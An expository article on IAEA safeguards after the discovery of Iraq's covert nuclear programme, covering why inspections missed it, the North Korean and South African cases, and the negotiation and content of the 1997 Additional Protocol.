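# IAEA safeguards after Iraq: the Additional Protocol and information-driven verification

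## What Iraq hid and why inspectors did not see it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, a system of reports, measurements and inspections, to check that States which have renounced nuclear weapons do not make them from their civilian nuclear material. Until 1991, safeguards dealt almost entirely with the material and plants that States had declared. That year, after the Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that had been growing for about a decade, partly on a site that the IAEA visited twice a year. The reforms that followed still shape the IAEA's work. The most important is the Additional Protocol of 1997, which widened what States declare and where inspectors may go.

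Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, the five States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being and promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA verify this, and in return can expect access to civilian nuclear technology. Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969.

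A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and obtaining either is the hardest part of building one. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to around 90% for a weapon. Plutonium forms when the common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. A State must then separate the plutonium chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which a bomb cannot be ruled out, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

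### How a comprehensive safeguards agreement works

Each non-nuclear-weapon State in the NPT must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all its nuclear material under safeguards. These agreements follow INFCIRC/153, a model the IAEA published in 1972. Under paragraph 28 of the model, safeguards aim to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in a timely manner, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking declared material out of peaceful use.

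The State does the first part of the work. It sends the Agency an initial report on all its nuclear material and a description of each plant. It then divides its plants into "material balance areas" and keeps accounts for each, with a report on every change in stock and another after every physical stocktaking. The central sum is simple:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock as measured

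Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. Its books should show 520 kg. If the stocktaking finds 518 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. That may mean theft or imprecise measurement, so the Agency has to give the limits of accuracy with the figure. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records and take their own measurements and samples. Between visits, seals on containers and cameras in storage areas give them reason to believe that the material they last measured is still there.

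INFCIRC/153 was also meant to limit the burden on the nuclear industry. The Agency may request only the minimum information it needs, and a State may object to individual inspectors. Once the Agency and the State have agreed on a plant's "strategic points", the places where measurement or surveillance is most informative, routine inspectors have access only to those points and the records. Their time is also capped. A plant with little material gets at most one routine inspection a year. For a larger plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling is 30 × √E person-days a year, though never less than one and a half person-years. E is the stock or the yearly throughput, whichever is greater, in a unit that counts plutonium in full and discounts uranium steeply as its enrichment falls. Because of the square root, quadrupling a plant's material only doubles the inspection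 time allowed by the formula.

These measures can work well against diversion, because diverted material leaves a gap in someone's accounts. They are less suited to finding undeclared activities, because uranium that never entered the accounts leaves no such gap. Safeguards staff call a declaration correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the State had to declare. Iraq's accounts for its declared material were largely correct, but its declaration was far from complete.

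### What Iraq built

Iraq's declared nuclear facilities were at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad, and were mainly two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by one of the chief inspectors of 1991, these took up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about the rest of the site.

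Iraq's secret programme grew out of an open one that had failed. In 1976 France sold Iraq a larger reactor, known as Osirak. Israel bombed it in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start, convinced that Iraq meant to make plutonium in it. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who ran the weapons programme for most of the 1980s, later told inspectors that the enrichment effort could not have gone ahead without the raid. Albright (1997), who had taken part in the inspections, gives the fullest technical history in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. By his account, the leadership decided on enrichment in late 1981 and chose electromagnetic separation as the main route.

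In this process, operators turn uranium into a beam of electrically charged atoms and send it through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so the two isotopes land in separate collectors. The United States had used the method in the Manhattan Project and dropped it after the war as costly and laborious. Iraq accepted these drawbacks because much of the American design work was public, the main equipment was on no export-control list, and the big, static machines suited engineers with little experience. Even the magnets, with poles 4.5 metres across, attracted no notice, because Iraq ordered the iron from a European foundry as rough castings and did at home the machining that would have revealed their purpose.

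Iraq ran the prototypes at Tuwaitha itself, from 1987 in Building 80. It hired a Yugoslav construction firm for the production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, then used the same plans to build a copy at Ash Sharqat with only Iraqi labour. If an enemy found one plant, the other might survive. Iraq buried the power lines to Tarmiya to hide how much electricity the plant would draw.

A second group worked on gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders in which the heavier isotope drifts outward. The group moved from Tuwaitha to Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, in 1987, and received substantial help from German specialists from 1988 on. The table compares the plans with what existed when allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991. The uranium figures come from Albright, who drew on Iraqi declarations and on progress reports that inspectors had seized.

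| Undeclared work | Plan | State in January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation, Tuwaitha | Prototypes | About 640 g of uranium made, at 7.2% enrichment on average |
| Electromagnetic separation, Tarmiya | 90 separators, about 13 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year | 8 separators installed; about 685 g made, at 4% on average |
| Electromagnetic separation, Ash Sharqat | Copy of Tarmiya | Construction 80–90% complete, no separators |
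| Centrifuges, Rashdiya | 1,000 machines, 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year | A few years from a working plant |
| Plutonium, Tuwaitha | A secret 40 MW reactor | Project shelved; 5 or 6 g separated |

Iraq made its plutonium using items the inspectors could see. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), also written by former inspectors, reports that Iraq put fuel into a model fuel bundle, supplied with its Soviet reactor for display, and used it to make about 3 g of plutonium. Another 3 g came from fuel elements that the Agency had agreed to exempt from safeguards.

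Estimates of the programme's size vary with what they include. Albright puts the cost of the enrichment effort at more than $1 billion. Davis and Kay put the cost of the whole programme, including personnel, at perhaps $5–10 billion, with some 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

### How the programme came to light

United Nations Security Council Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991, which set the terms of the ceasefire, required Iraq to declare everything it had that could be used for a nuclear weapon. It also gave IAEA inspectors access, in principle, to any site in the country, a right that no safeguards agreement contains. Iraq first denied having any weapons-usable material. Its next declaration, on 27 April, covered 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of Agency reports by the Federation of American Scientists, lists what that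 declaration omitted: Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, the centrifuge sites, the plants that made feed material and the weapons laboratories.

The first team arrived in mid-May and split into two groups. One looked for the material that had been under safeguards before the war and soon found most of it. Iraqi staff had buried the irradiated fuel in farmland pits during the bombing, and they showed the inspectors where. The other group searched the rest of Tuwaitha for traces of a secret programme but made no progress. Somebody had stripped the ruined buildings, scattered rubble over them and burned records. At Tarmiya the inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit Iraq's claim that the site was a transformer factory, but they could not work out its real purpose.

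Sources outside the inspectorate revealed what Iraq was hiding. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspection team had left. A defector described a huge electromagnetic separation project he claimed to have worked on, and particles on the clothing of people who had been held in Iraq also suggested enrichment. Manhattan Project veterans then studied the inspectors' own pictures of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be magnet poles.

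On 23 June guards kept the second team out of a military camp where intelligence indicated the equipment was. The camp was empty when the inspectors got in three days later. On 28 June they arrived without notice at another camp, at Falluja. While guards argued at the gate, team members climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Others drove round the camp, caught up with the convoy and photographed it, and Iraqis fired at them.

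On 7 July, under threat of further sanctions, Iraq admitted to electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, some imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some extracted at home from phosphate ore. On 18 July the IAEA's Board of Governors, the member States that oversee the Agency, found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement.

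Iraq still denied that it had been designing a weapon. In late September a team led by Kay found the programme's files in central Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the team in a parking lot for about four days to stop it from leaving with the papers. The documents described work on an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the core until it goes critical. In October Iraq conceded that its Al Atheer site supported weapons development.

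Iraq kept one large part of its nuclear weapons programme hidden until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister in charge of the programme, fled the country. Iraq then invited an IAEA delegation to Baghdad and told it of a crash programme begun shortly after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq had planned to extract the highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded reactor fuel and use it to build one bomb within six months.

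### How close Iraq had come

The early estimates were alarming. Davis and Kay put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb, and thought that Tarmiya, at its design performance, could have made 15–30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. In July 1991, British intelligence analysts had a report that Iraq had already made enough material for one device, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 war. They did not believe the report, but they knew so little about the programme that they would not rule out a larger stock than they had assumed.

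Albright's later figures are more modest and rest on better evidence, because he could use the monthly progress reports. In November 1990, its best month, Tarmiya ran at about 5% of its design output. The machines at Tuwaitha averaged about 15% of design output over that year. Inspectors had at first misread an Iraqi statistic called "availability" as the share of time a machine ran at its design values, when it meant the share of a run spent collecting any material at all. Multiplying the amounts in the table by their enrichments gives just over 70 g of uranium-235 from nine years of electromagnetic work, nearly all of it in material far too dilute for a weapon.

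The estimates agree more closely in their dates than in their tone. Eighteen to thirty months from the bombing of January 1991 gives mid-1992 to mid-1993. Albright gives similar dates of 1992 if Iraq had fed the plant with low-enriched uranium and mid-1993 if it had used natural uranium. But he treats these as the earliest possible dates and expects that Iraq would have needed at least a year or two more. His threshold is Iraq's own target of 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which is well under the Agency's significant quantity. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* projects that Iraq would have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

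In a summary of its findings for the Security Council, the IAEA (2003) concluded that Iraq had been "at, or close to, the threshold of success" in electromagnetic enrichment but had produced no more than a few grams of weapons-usable material. The production estimate is well supported, but the claim that Iraq was near success is hard to reconcile with a plant running at a twentieth of its design output, unless it means only that Iraq understood the physics and would have fixed the machines in time, as Albright thinks it would have.

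The crash programme was the more immediate danger. It was several months behind schedule when the bombing began, but might have produced a device by the summer or the end of 1991. This would have been a classic diversion of material that the Agency had measured and knew well. Inspectors checking the accounts would have discovered it at their next visit, but they came only twice a year, and the plan allowed six months for the work.

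### Why the inspections missed it

In letters to the Agency in July 1991, Iraq denied any breach. It argued that its research had not reached the stage at which it had to notify anyone, and that its enriched uranium fell far short of a 75 kg threshold. It also said it was using its yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore, for non-nuclear purposes such as anti-tank warheads.

The wording of INFCIRC/153 indicates that the Agency was entitled to see undeclared material as well as declared material. In paragraph 1 the State accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities", and paragraph 2 gives the Agency the right and the obligation to ensure that they apply to all of it. During the negotiations one government proposed limiting inspection to the material a State reports, but the others rejected this. A State can have small amounts exempted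 only if it asks, up to 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium (the latter weighted by enrichment) and 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Iraq had a better case on yellowcake, since full safeguards start only when uranium is pure enough for fuel or enrichment. But it had turned part of its stock into metal and into feed for the separators, which is well past that point.

So the law already covered everything Iraq hid, but INFCIRC/153 gave inspectors few means to find it. Routine access ended at the strategic points, and the State supplied most of the information. The drafters had also fixed the form of the Agency's technical conclusion as a statement of how much material was unaccounted for in each material balance area. That statement did not cover buildings outside those areas, even adjacent ones. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), a history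 from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, mainly blames these limits built into the safeguards system and treats the Agency's own performance as a lesser fault.

That seems too kind to the Agency, which had not used the powers it had. Paragraph 73 allowed it to request a special inspection, with access beyond the routine places, whenever the information from the State was not adequate for its task. By 1991 it had never done so. Its staff drew their conclusions plant by plant. They looked for secret plutonium production inside reactors they already inspected, but did not ask whether a State had undeclared material somewhere else. Davis and Kay recall that the Agency's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence services and would probably have rejected their information. These practices came from habit, not from any rule in INFCIRC/153, and they suited governments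 that did not want inspectors looking around.

Even a bolder IAEA would have needed to know where to look, and nobody told it. Davis and Kay know of no NPT party that ever asked for a special inspection in Iraq or offered data to justify one. The intelligence services had little to offer anyway. Like the IAEA and independent experts, they had overlooked electromagnetic separation because everyone thought the method was obsolete. During the war, allied planners thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant. They did not learn that it mattered until a few stray rockets hit the largest building and hundreds of people rushed to clear it out. The May 1991 inspections are the best evidence that inspectors needed outside information. The team had almost every right an inspector could want and walked through Tarmiya, but still needed a defector, aerial photographs and retired American engineers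 to learn what it had seen.

The importance of each cause varies across the programme. The few grams of plutonium went unnoticed because the system was designed to detect 8 kg and the rules allowed an exemption. The Agency's habits look worst at Tuwaitha, a large site where inspectors came twice a year and saw about a quarter of the site, although they could have used paragraph 73 to ask about the other buildings. Iraq later claimed that inspectors had been inside stores where yellowcake stood beside the material they were checking, and had remarked that the yellowcake was not subject to inspection. But neither a broader reading of the agreement nor more inspection days would have sent inspectors to Tarmiya, a supposed transformer factory 45 km north of Baghdad, without some reason to suspect it.

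## How the rules were changed between 1991 and 1997

Shortly after the finding against Iraq in the summer of 1991, the IAEA's staff, the Secretariat, began an intensive review of safeguards under Director General Hans Blix. Some changes needed no new law. That September, the United States told the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member States, that governments should let the Agency make full use of its existing powers, including special inspections of undeclared plants. The Board took three decisions with this aim between February 1992 and February 1993. The larger changes took until May 1997 because they required rights that most governments thought the existing agreements did not give the Agency.

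### The Board's first decisions

In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that, in any State with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the Agency may use special inspections to make sure that all the State's peaceful nuclear material is under safeguards. The Board added nothing to the wording of paragraph 73, but it showed the Secretariat that it would back a request. It also expected such requests to be rare, and the procedure makes them awkward because a request comes close to an accusation. The Agency has to tell a State that its information is inadequate and ask for access to a particular place. A State that objects can go to arbitration, but the Board can demand access without delay and report a refusal to the United Nations Security Council.

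The same month, the Board changed the deadline for States to describe new plants. INFCIRC/153 calls for design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives and leaves the details to the Subsidiary Arrangements, a technical document that each State agrees with the Agency. Code 3.1 of the standard version had set the deadline at 180 days before the first material arrived, so a State could lawfully spend years building an enrichment plant without reporting it. Under modified Code 3.1, the State reports a plant as soon as it decides to build it and adds detail as the design develops. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* ranks this change first among the improvements that needed no new authority.

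Iraq's unfinished plant at Ash Sharqat had not yet received any uranium, so under the old deadline Iraq could have argued that it did not yet have to report the plant to the Agency. Under the modified code, failing to report a plant under construction is already a breach, and inspectors need not prove that uranium will be delivered there. The rule's weakness is that it is part of the Subsidiary Arrangements, and Iran later claimed that it could go back to the old version.

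The third decision concerned trade. In January 1992 the Secretariat proposed that States with comprehensive agreements report their stocks, production, exports and imports of sensitive equipment and of certain non-nuclear materials, and that the Agency verify the reports. Russia agreed, but Japan opposed the whole idea, Canada opposed reporting production, and the United States opposed reporting either production or stocks. By May the Secretariat had cut the proposal to exports and imports but extended it to every State. The Board endorsed the revised proposal in February 1993, after the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, had obtained assurances that reporting was voluntary and that the Agency would not verify the reports. Most of the main supplier States had already promised much of the information.

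### Two tests: North Korea and South Africa

While the Board was debating these measures, inspectors had to judge whether North Korea's and South Africa's declarations were complete. Both countries had run nuclear plants for years without full safeguards. The accounting that INFCIRC/153 relies on starts from an opening stock, and no inspector had watched that stock build up in either country.

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. In its initial report, the country declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single campaign in 1990 from damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant. Chemists can date separated plutonium because the isotope plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known rate. Reprocessing removes the americium, so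 the amount formed since then shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several campaigns between 1989 and 1991, and the waste did not match the declared plutonium. North Korea had evidently separated more than it admitted, but the samples could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

The waste from the missing campaigns might have settled that. American satellite images showed two places near the reprocessing plant that looked like waste stores, one apparently disguised with earth and trees. North Korea said they were military sites with no nuclear purpose. On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection of both, and later that month the Secretariat showed the images to the Board in a closed session. The Board gave North Korea a month to comply, but on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in breach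 of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which in May called on North Korea to honour the agreement but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but never allowed the special inspection.

This was the first time the Agency had used paragraph 73 against a State's will. Romania's new government had requested the only earlier special inspection, in 1992, to clear up questions about a small plutonium experiment carried out under Ceaușescu. The Agency has made little use of the power since. When Syria blocked further visits connected with a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007, the Agency did not request a special inspection, although the United States had raised the possibility. On this record, special inspections serve as a last formal step before a case goes to the Security Council and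 hardly at all as a way to gather information.

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and that September the General Conference asked Blix to verify that the country's inventory was complete. A pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba was difficult to verify because it had made highly enriched uranium for more than a decade with no inspectors present. The Agency's staff used the plant's operating records to calculate how much uranium-235 had gone in and how much had come out as product and waste. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built and then dismantled six nuclear weapons. The Agency then added weapons specialists to its team, and the government let them visit the sites they asked to see and interview people who had worked on the programme. The Agency concluded that the declared uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

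The evidence supported only a finding of "consistent". Records that old leave a margin of error, and a State that had kept back a modest amount might have stayed within it. The conclusion was stronger because the South African government's openness gave inspectors many chances to find a contradiction. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996), which put the reform proposals before the General Conference, cites Iraq and North Korea as the reasons for new measures and South Africa as proof of what transparency can achieve. The South African and North Korean cases also suggest why the reformers wanted a milder kind of access than the special inspection. Inspectors could follow up small doubts as they arose in South Africa, whereas in North Korea they lost the public confrontation that was their only way to pursue them.

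### Programme 93+2

In spring 1993 the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, made up of outside experts who advise the Director General, recommended a system that could give significant confidence that a State has no undeclared nuclear activities. The Secretariat responded in December with a plan to work out the technical, legal and financial aspects of such a system. It called the plan Programme 93+2 because it began in 1993 and was to deliver its proposals within two years, in time for the April 1995 conference at which the NPT's parties had to decide whether to extend the treaty.

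Member States opened some of their own sites for field trials. In one set, inspectors already on a site asked to see other places there at very short notice, and they got in within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. In other trials, States marked in advance the places where they would want to shield sensitive information, and the Secretariat reported that this was easy to do and avoided surprises. The trials provided good evidence about the burden on a willing host but little about whether inspectors could catch a State with something to hide, since every host had volunteered.

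The Secretariat brought its proposals to the Board in March 1995. The Board did not rule on individual measures. It did decide that safeguards under comprehensive agreements should verify both the correctness and the completeness of a State's declarations, to give credible assurance that the State had diverted no declared material and had no undeclared nuclear activities. In June the Secretariat divided the measures into those it believed it could carry out under existing agreements (Part 1) and those for which it wanted new authority (Part 2).

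Part 1 included questionnaires about each State's own accounting system and its closed-down plants, environmental sampling (collecting traces from surfaces, soil or water) at places inspectors already visited, more unannounced inspections, and cameras that sent pictures to Vienna by satellite. The Board "took note" of this plan, which is weaker than approving it, and expected the Secretariat to consult States on the details, so progress depended on their goodwill. The IAEA sent the accounting questionnaire to 59 States and two regional systems, and had received 25 replies by the end of July 1996. The technical work moved faster. Inspectors had begun taking baseline samples at enrichment plants and at hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators handle radioactive material by remote control, and the Agency expected about 100 inspectors to be trained in sampling by that September.

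Part 2 covered wider declarations, access beyond the strategic points, and sampling at places the State had not declared. In November 1995 the Secretariat put these into a first draft of a protocol that would be added to each State's safeguards agreement.

### Did the Agency already have the authority?

The line between the two parts depended on how one read INFCIRC/153. The Secretariat set out two readings for the Board in February 1995. On the first, the agreements oblige the Agency to verify both that a State has not diverted declared material and that it has no undeclared material, so they must also give the Agency the means to do this. The argument relies on Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires treaties to be read in good faith and in the light of their object and purpose. Spain took this view. It thought the proposals served the purpose of INFCIRC/153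 and contradicted nothing in it, so an interpretative declaration by the Board or the General Conference might be enough.

On the second reading, an obligation does not in itself give the Agency a power. A State that accepts safeguards consents to particular measures, and the Agency may use only those the agreement provides for. Egypt argued for this restrictive approach. The Group of 77 and the European Union did not go as far in general terms, but both held that measures beyond the existing arrangements required new legal commitments. The European Union also held that these commitments had to be explicit and voluntary.

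The text partly supports both readings. Paragraph 2, on all peaceful nuclear material, and paragraph 73, on special inspections, support the first. The Board had relied on these provisions against North Korea two years before the argument in Vienna, without any protocol. But paragraph 2 also limits the purpose of safeguards to verifying that material "is not diverted", and the access rules restrict routine inspectors to the strategic points. Those rules do not clearly give inspectors a right to enter a factory that makes centrifuge parts but holds no uranium.

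The first reading is therefore stronger on the aim of safeguards and the second on many of the means, which is roughly the position the Secretariat reached. It told the Board that the agreements should not be read as giving more authority than they clearly implied. Each agreement has two parties, so the Agency could not interpret it alone, and a State that let inspectors in without being obliged to could change its mind. Germany added that the Agency's existing right to special inspections was adequate for a real confrontation, but that the Agency still needed a new "safeguards culture" of full cooperation in such cases. The United States accepted that States could grant the new powers in different legal forms as long as the substance was the same, partly because this avoided having to settle the limits of the old powers.

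Nobody settled whether the Agency already had the powers that the protocol would grant. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, this question received little debate for something so fundamental, because most governments either wanted an explicit new instrument or were willing to proceed as if they needed one. Once States had negotiated a separate protocol to grant certain powers, it became difficult to claim that the Agency had always held them. In a State without the protocol, the Agency still has to judge whether a declaration is complete, but mainly with tools designed for checking whether one is correct.

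### Committee 24

In June 1996 the Board set up a committee, open to all member States, to turn the draft protocol into a final text. Committee 24, as it became known, first met in July, with representatives of 61 States, and finished in April 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010), a Brookhaven paper, attributes this speed to the fairly complete draft the Secretariat had given the committee. The Secretariat wrote three versions between November 1995 and May 1996, and the committee's chairman wrote three more.

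The committee's summary records show who proposed and opposed what, but they omit the private talks in which delegates often settled the hardest points. The records are therefore more useful for learning what governments asked for than why they made concessions.

The most fundamental dispute was over the grounds for inspectors' access. The Secretariat's drafts listed the places inspectors could visit but, with two exceptions, gave no purpose for the visits. Japan, Brazil and Egypt wanted to allow access only where there was a question about a State's declaration or an inconsistency in it, and Brazil had earlier asked that the inconsistency be "significant". Australia, Greece and Sweden objected that if inspectors needed a specific doubt before entering a building next to a declared facility, a State could again hide work on a declared site, as Iraq had at Tuwaitha. The United States agreed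 with them about nuclear sites but warned that the Agency would be "fighting the last war" if it could not deal with undeclared sites too.

Under the chairman's compromise, the grounds for access depended on the location. Where a State has declared nuclear material, inspectors may enter to check that nothing undeclared is there, even if they have no doubt to resolve. Elsewhere they need a question or an inconsistency. This suited the industrial States, whose governments already regulated nuclear sites closely but had little control over private firms outside them. In return for wider access, Germany and Japan obtained a promise that the Agency would not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Nobody defined these words, and some delegations admitted they could not tell them apart.

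South Korea tried to narrow the grounds further by proposing that inspectors could take samples at places without declared nuclear material only to resolve questions raised by the State's own declarations or by earlier visits. The Secretariat pointed out that this would rule out published information. It would also have ruled out intelligence from other governments. No other State supported the proposal.

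#### Notice periods

The Secretariat wanted to give 24 hours' notice of most visits, and none when inspectors were already on a site for another reason. Japan, Belgium, Germany and Egypt responded by proposing 24 hours' notice everywhere. Algeria then asked for 36 hours, and Egypt and Syria for 48. These longer periods would have been a step backwards, since INFCIRC/153 already allowed some routine inspections without notice.

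Some of the objections to short notice were practical. The Secretariat said an inspector should not need to give a day's notice to look behind a door in a control room, but accepted that somebody might have to find the key to a disused building next to it. In its own trials, the Secretariat had needed to give two hours' notice at most. Germany, which had wanted 24 hours throughout, came to support a text that allowed two hours or less on a site, and most of the committee followed. Japan suggested the final wording, under which the Agency may give less than two hours' notice in "exceptional circumstances". Japan had in mind a "hot pursuit" or a clear danger like the one in Iraq. The Secretariat thought "hot pursuit" too dramatic and wanted "exceptional circumstances" to include an inspector seeing something puzzling. The committee left the term undefined, and the Agency decides when it applies.

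#### Private research and constitutional limits

The first draft would have required States to describe, "to the extent known" to them, all research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from uranium ore to spent fuel) that involved no nuclear material. Such research can advance far without uranium, and the Secretariat told the committee that a State could take centrifuge development to a very late stage before needing any. Germany answered that numerous separate bodies in German industry and science did this work, many of them outside State control, and that it could not promise to report what it had no power to find out.

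The resulting reporting duty depends on who is behind the research. A State must report all such research that it funds, authorises or controls, or that others carry out on its behalf. For purely private work, it must make "every reasonable effort" to report, and only if the work concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the treatment of certain highly radioactive wastes. Private research on reactor design or fuel fabrication need not be reported. Mexico warned that "every reasonable effort" was imprecise and might create loopholes, while the United Kingdom and the chairman insisted that it was a serious obligation. Much depends on the State, because a government that wants to avoid knowing about a laboratory can present very little effort as reasonable.

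Negotiators also disagreed over whether national law could limit a State's obligations under the protocol. In July 1996 Germany and Belgium wanted to make the duty to report subject to national law. The Secretariat objected that this would leave States free to neutralise the protocol by legislation. Egypt proposed a general clause on constitutional obligations and "the demands of sovereignty". A large majority rejected it in January 1997, arguing that a State exercises its sovereignty when it accepts a treaty. By then Germany had changed its position and was telling Algeria, which still wanted an exception for national legislation, that countries would have to adapt their laws to the protocol.

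Germany still objected to guaranteeing access to private property. It argued that its constitution protected individuals against searches, and that safety or environmental rules did not give the government enough power to guarantee inspectors entry to any building in the country. Australia replied that treaty obligations prevail over domestic law. Spain accepted the principle but thought that private premises without nuclear work needed a looser rule. The final text contains no constitutional exception, though its preamble recalls that the Agency must respect the rights of individuals. The State must unconditionally provide access to places with nuclear material. For most other places, a State that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency by other means, an approach the Secretariat had borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

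This outcome was better for the Agency than it may appear. A constitutional exception would have let a State refuse access and do nothing more. Under the agreed wording, a State that cannot give access must still help answer the question that led the inspectors to ask for it.

#### Manufacturing, exports and imports

The Secretariat also wanted to know who made key equipment and how much they made. The United States argued that a gap between what a factory could produce and what it reported producing might reveal a secret programme. Brazil and Belgium considered output figures commercially sensitive, and Germany said that orders of magnitude would be enough. In the end, states only had to describe the "scale of operations" at each location.

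The list of activities to report became shorter as well. It had included the manufacture of tritium, beryllium and boron-10, which have both nuclear and other uses. Japan argued that if safeguards prevented atomic bombs, there was no need to worry about materials for hydrogen bombs. Australia pointed out that tritium is also used in boosted fission weapons, which a competent beginner could build. The committee kept electromagnetic separators on the list but dropped all three materials, and the chairman encouraged States to report their manufacture voluntarily.

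The Secretariat wanted to make the voluntary 1993 scheme for reporting trade legally binding. It asked for information on export licences and, where available, on actual exports and imports. China and Iran thought licences were a poor guide because a licensed sale may never take place. Germany, Egypt, Switzerland and Spain opposed any reporting of imports. The final rule drew on an idea from the European Community, which had pointed out in 1992 that many countries did not license imports and so had no record of them. The exporting State reports each export of listed equipment, and the importing State confirms a delivery only if the Agency asks.

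The Secretariat had suggested early on that it verify certain imports itself, but that suggestion was gone before the committee met. The remaining check compares two governments' paperwork, and it fails if the seller has no duty to report or the goods are not on the list. Iraq's rough magnet castings would have been a hard case even for a stricter system.

#### Which States the protocol would cover

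The Secretariat had written its drafts for States with comprehensive agreements, and these States did not want to carry the burden alone. The five nuclear-weapon States offer some civilian plants for inspection under their agreements, while India, Israel and Pakistan, outside the NPT, had accepted safeguards only on particular items. Egypt wanted the protocol to apply to everyone. India said that the measures had nothing to do with its kind of agreement, and in October 1996 the nuclear-weapon States sided with India on the title, wanting it to refer only to comprehensive agreements. Russia added that inspecting the vast number of nuclear plants in the weapon States would cost far too much.

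The nuclear-weapon States changed their position over the winter, because acceptance by Germany, Japan and other important non-nuclear-weapon States depended on it. In January 1997 the chairman announced an understanding that the nuclear-weapon States would state their commitments before the Board approved the protocol, with "a certain degree of parallelism" between the two groups. Each nuclear-weapon State would choose its own measures. Australia wanted the understanding to say that they would consult the Agency first, but China objected and the phrase was dropped. There was a technical case for treating the nuclear-weapon States differently, since undeclared weapons work is not a breach in a State that may keep its weapons. Their participation mattered mainly for fairness and because they could report exports to other States.

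The Board approved the text without change on 15 May 1997, and the Agency published it as INFCIRC/540. At the same meeting the United States promised to accept the whole protocol except where national security was directly at stake. France and the United Kingdom offered measures, including access, for activities that involved non-nuclear-weapon States. Russia and China made similar offers that did not include access. India, Pakistan and Cuba maintained that the protocol did not concern them, and Israel said it would look for measures that might be relevant. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* finds that the Board could not have reached consensus without the five nuclear-weapon States' commitments.

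The foreword to the Model Additional Protocol requires States with comprehensive safeguards agreements to include every measure in the model if they conclude a protocol. These States remained free to keep their existing agreements without adding one. An early draft described the protocol as meant for States "willing" to strengthen safeguards. Algeria had that word removed, and the final text refers to protocols "that are to be concluded", which sounds like a duty, but no delegation proposed such a duty and the committee never debated one.

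## What a State must declare under the Additional Protocol

A State has 180 days after the protocol enters into force to send the IAEA its first declaration. Article 2 sets out what the declaration must contain, Article 3 sets the deadlines, and two annexes list the equipment and materials covered. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), which reprints the model text, reports that 144 States and Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community) had a protocol in force at the end of 2025.

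Most of the new declaration covers what a State needs to produce and use nuclear material, while the older accounts under INFCIRC/153 cover the material itself.

| Subject | What the State declares | When |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed research without nuclear material | General description and location | First declaration, then yearly |
| Private research on enrichment, reprocessing or certain wastes | The same, with "every reasonable effort" | First declaration, then yearly |
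| Nuclear sites | A map, and the use of every building | First declaration, then yearly |
| Manufacture of Annex I items | Scale of operations at each location | First declaration, then yearly |
| Mines and ore concentration plants | Location, status, capacity and national output | First declaration, then yearly |
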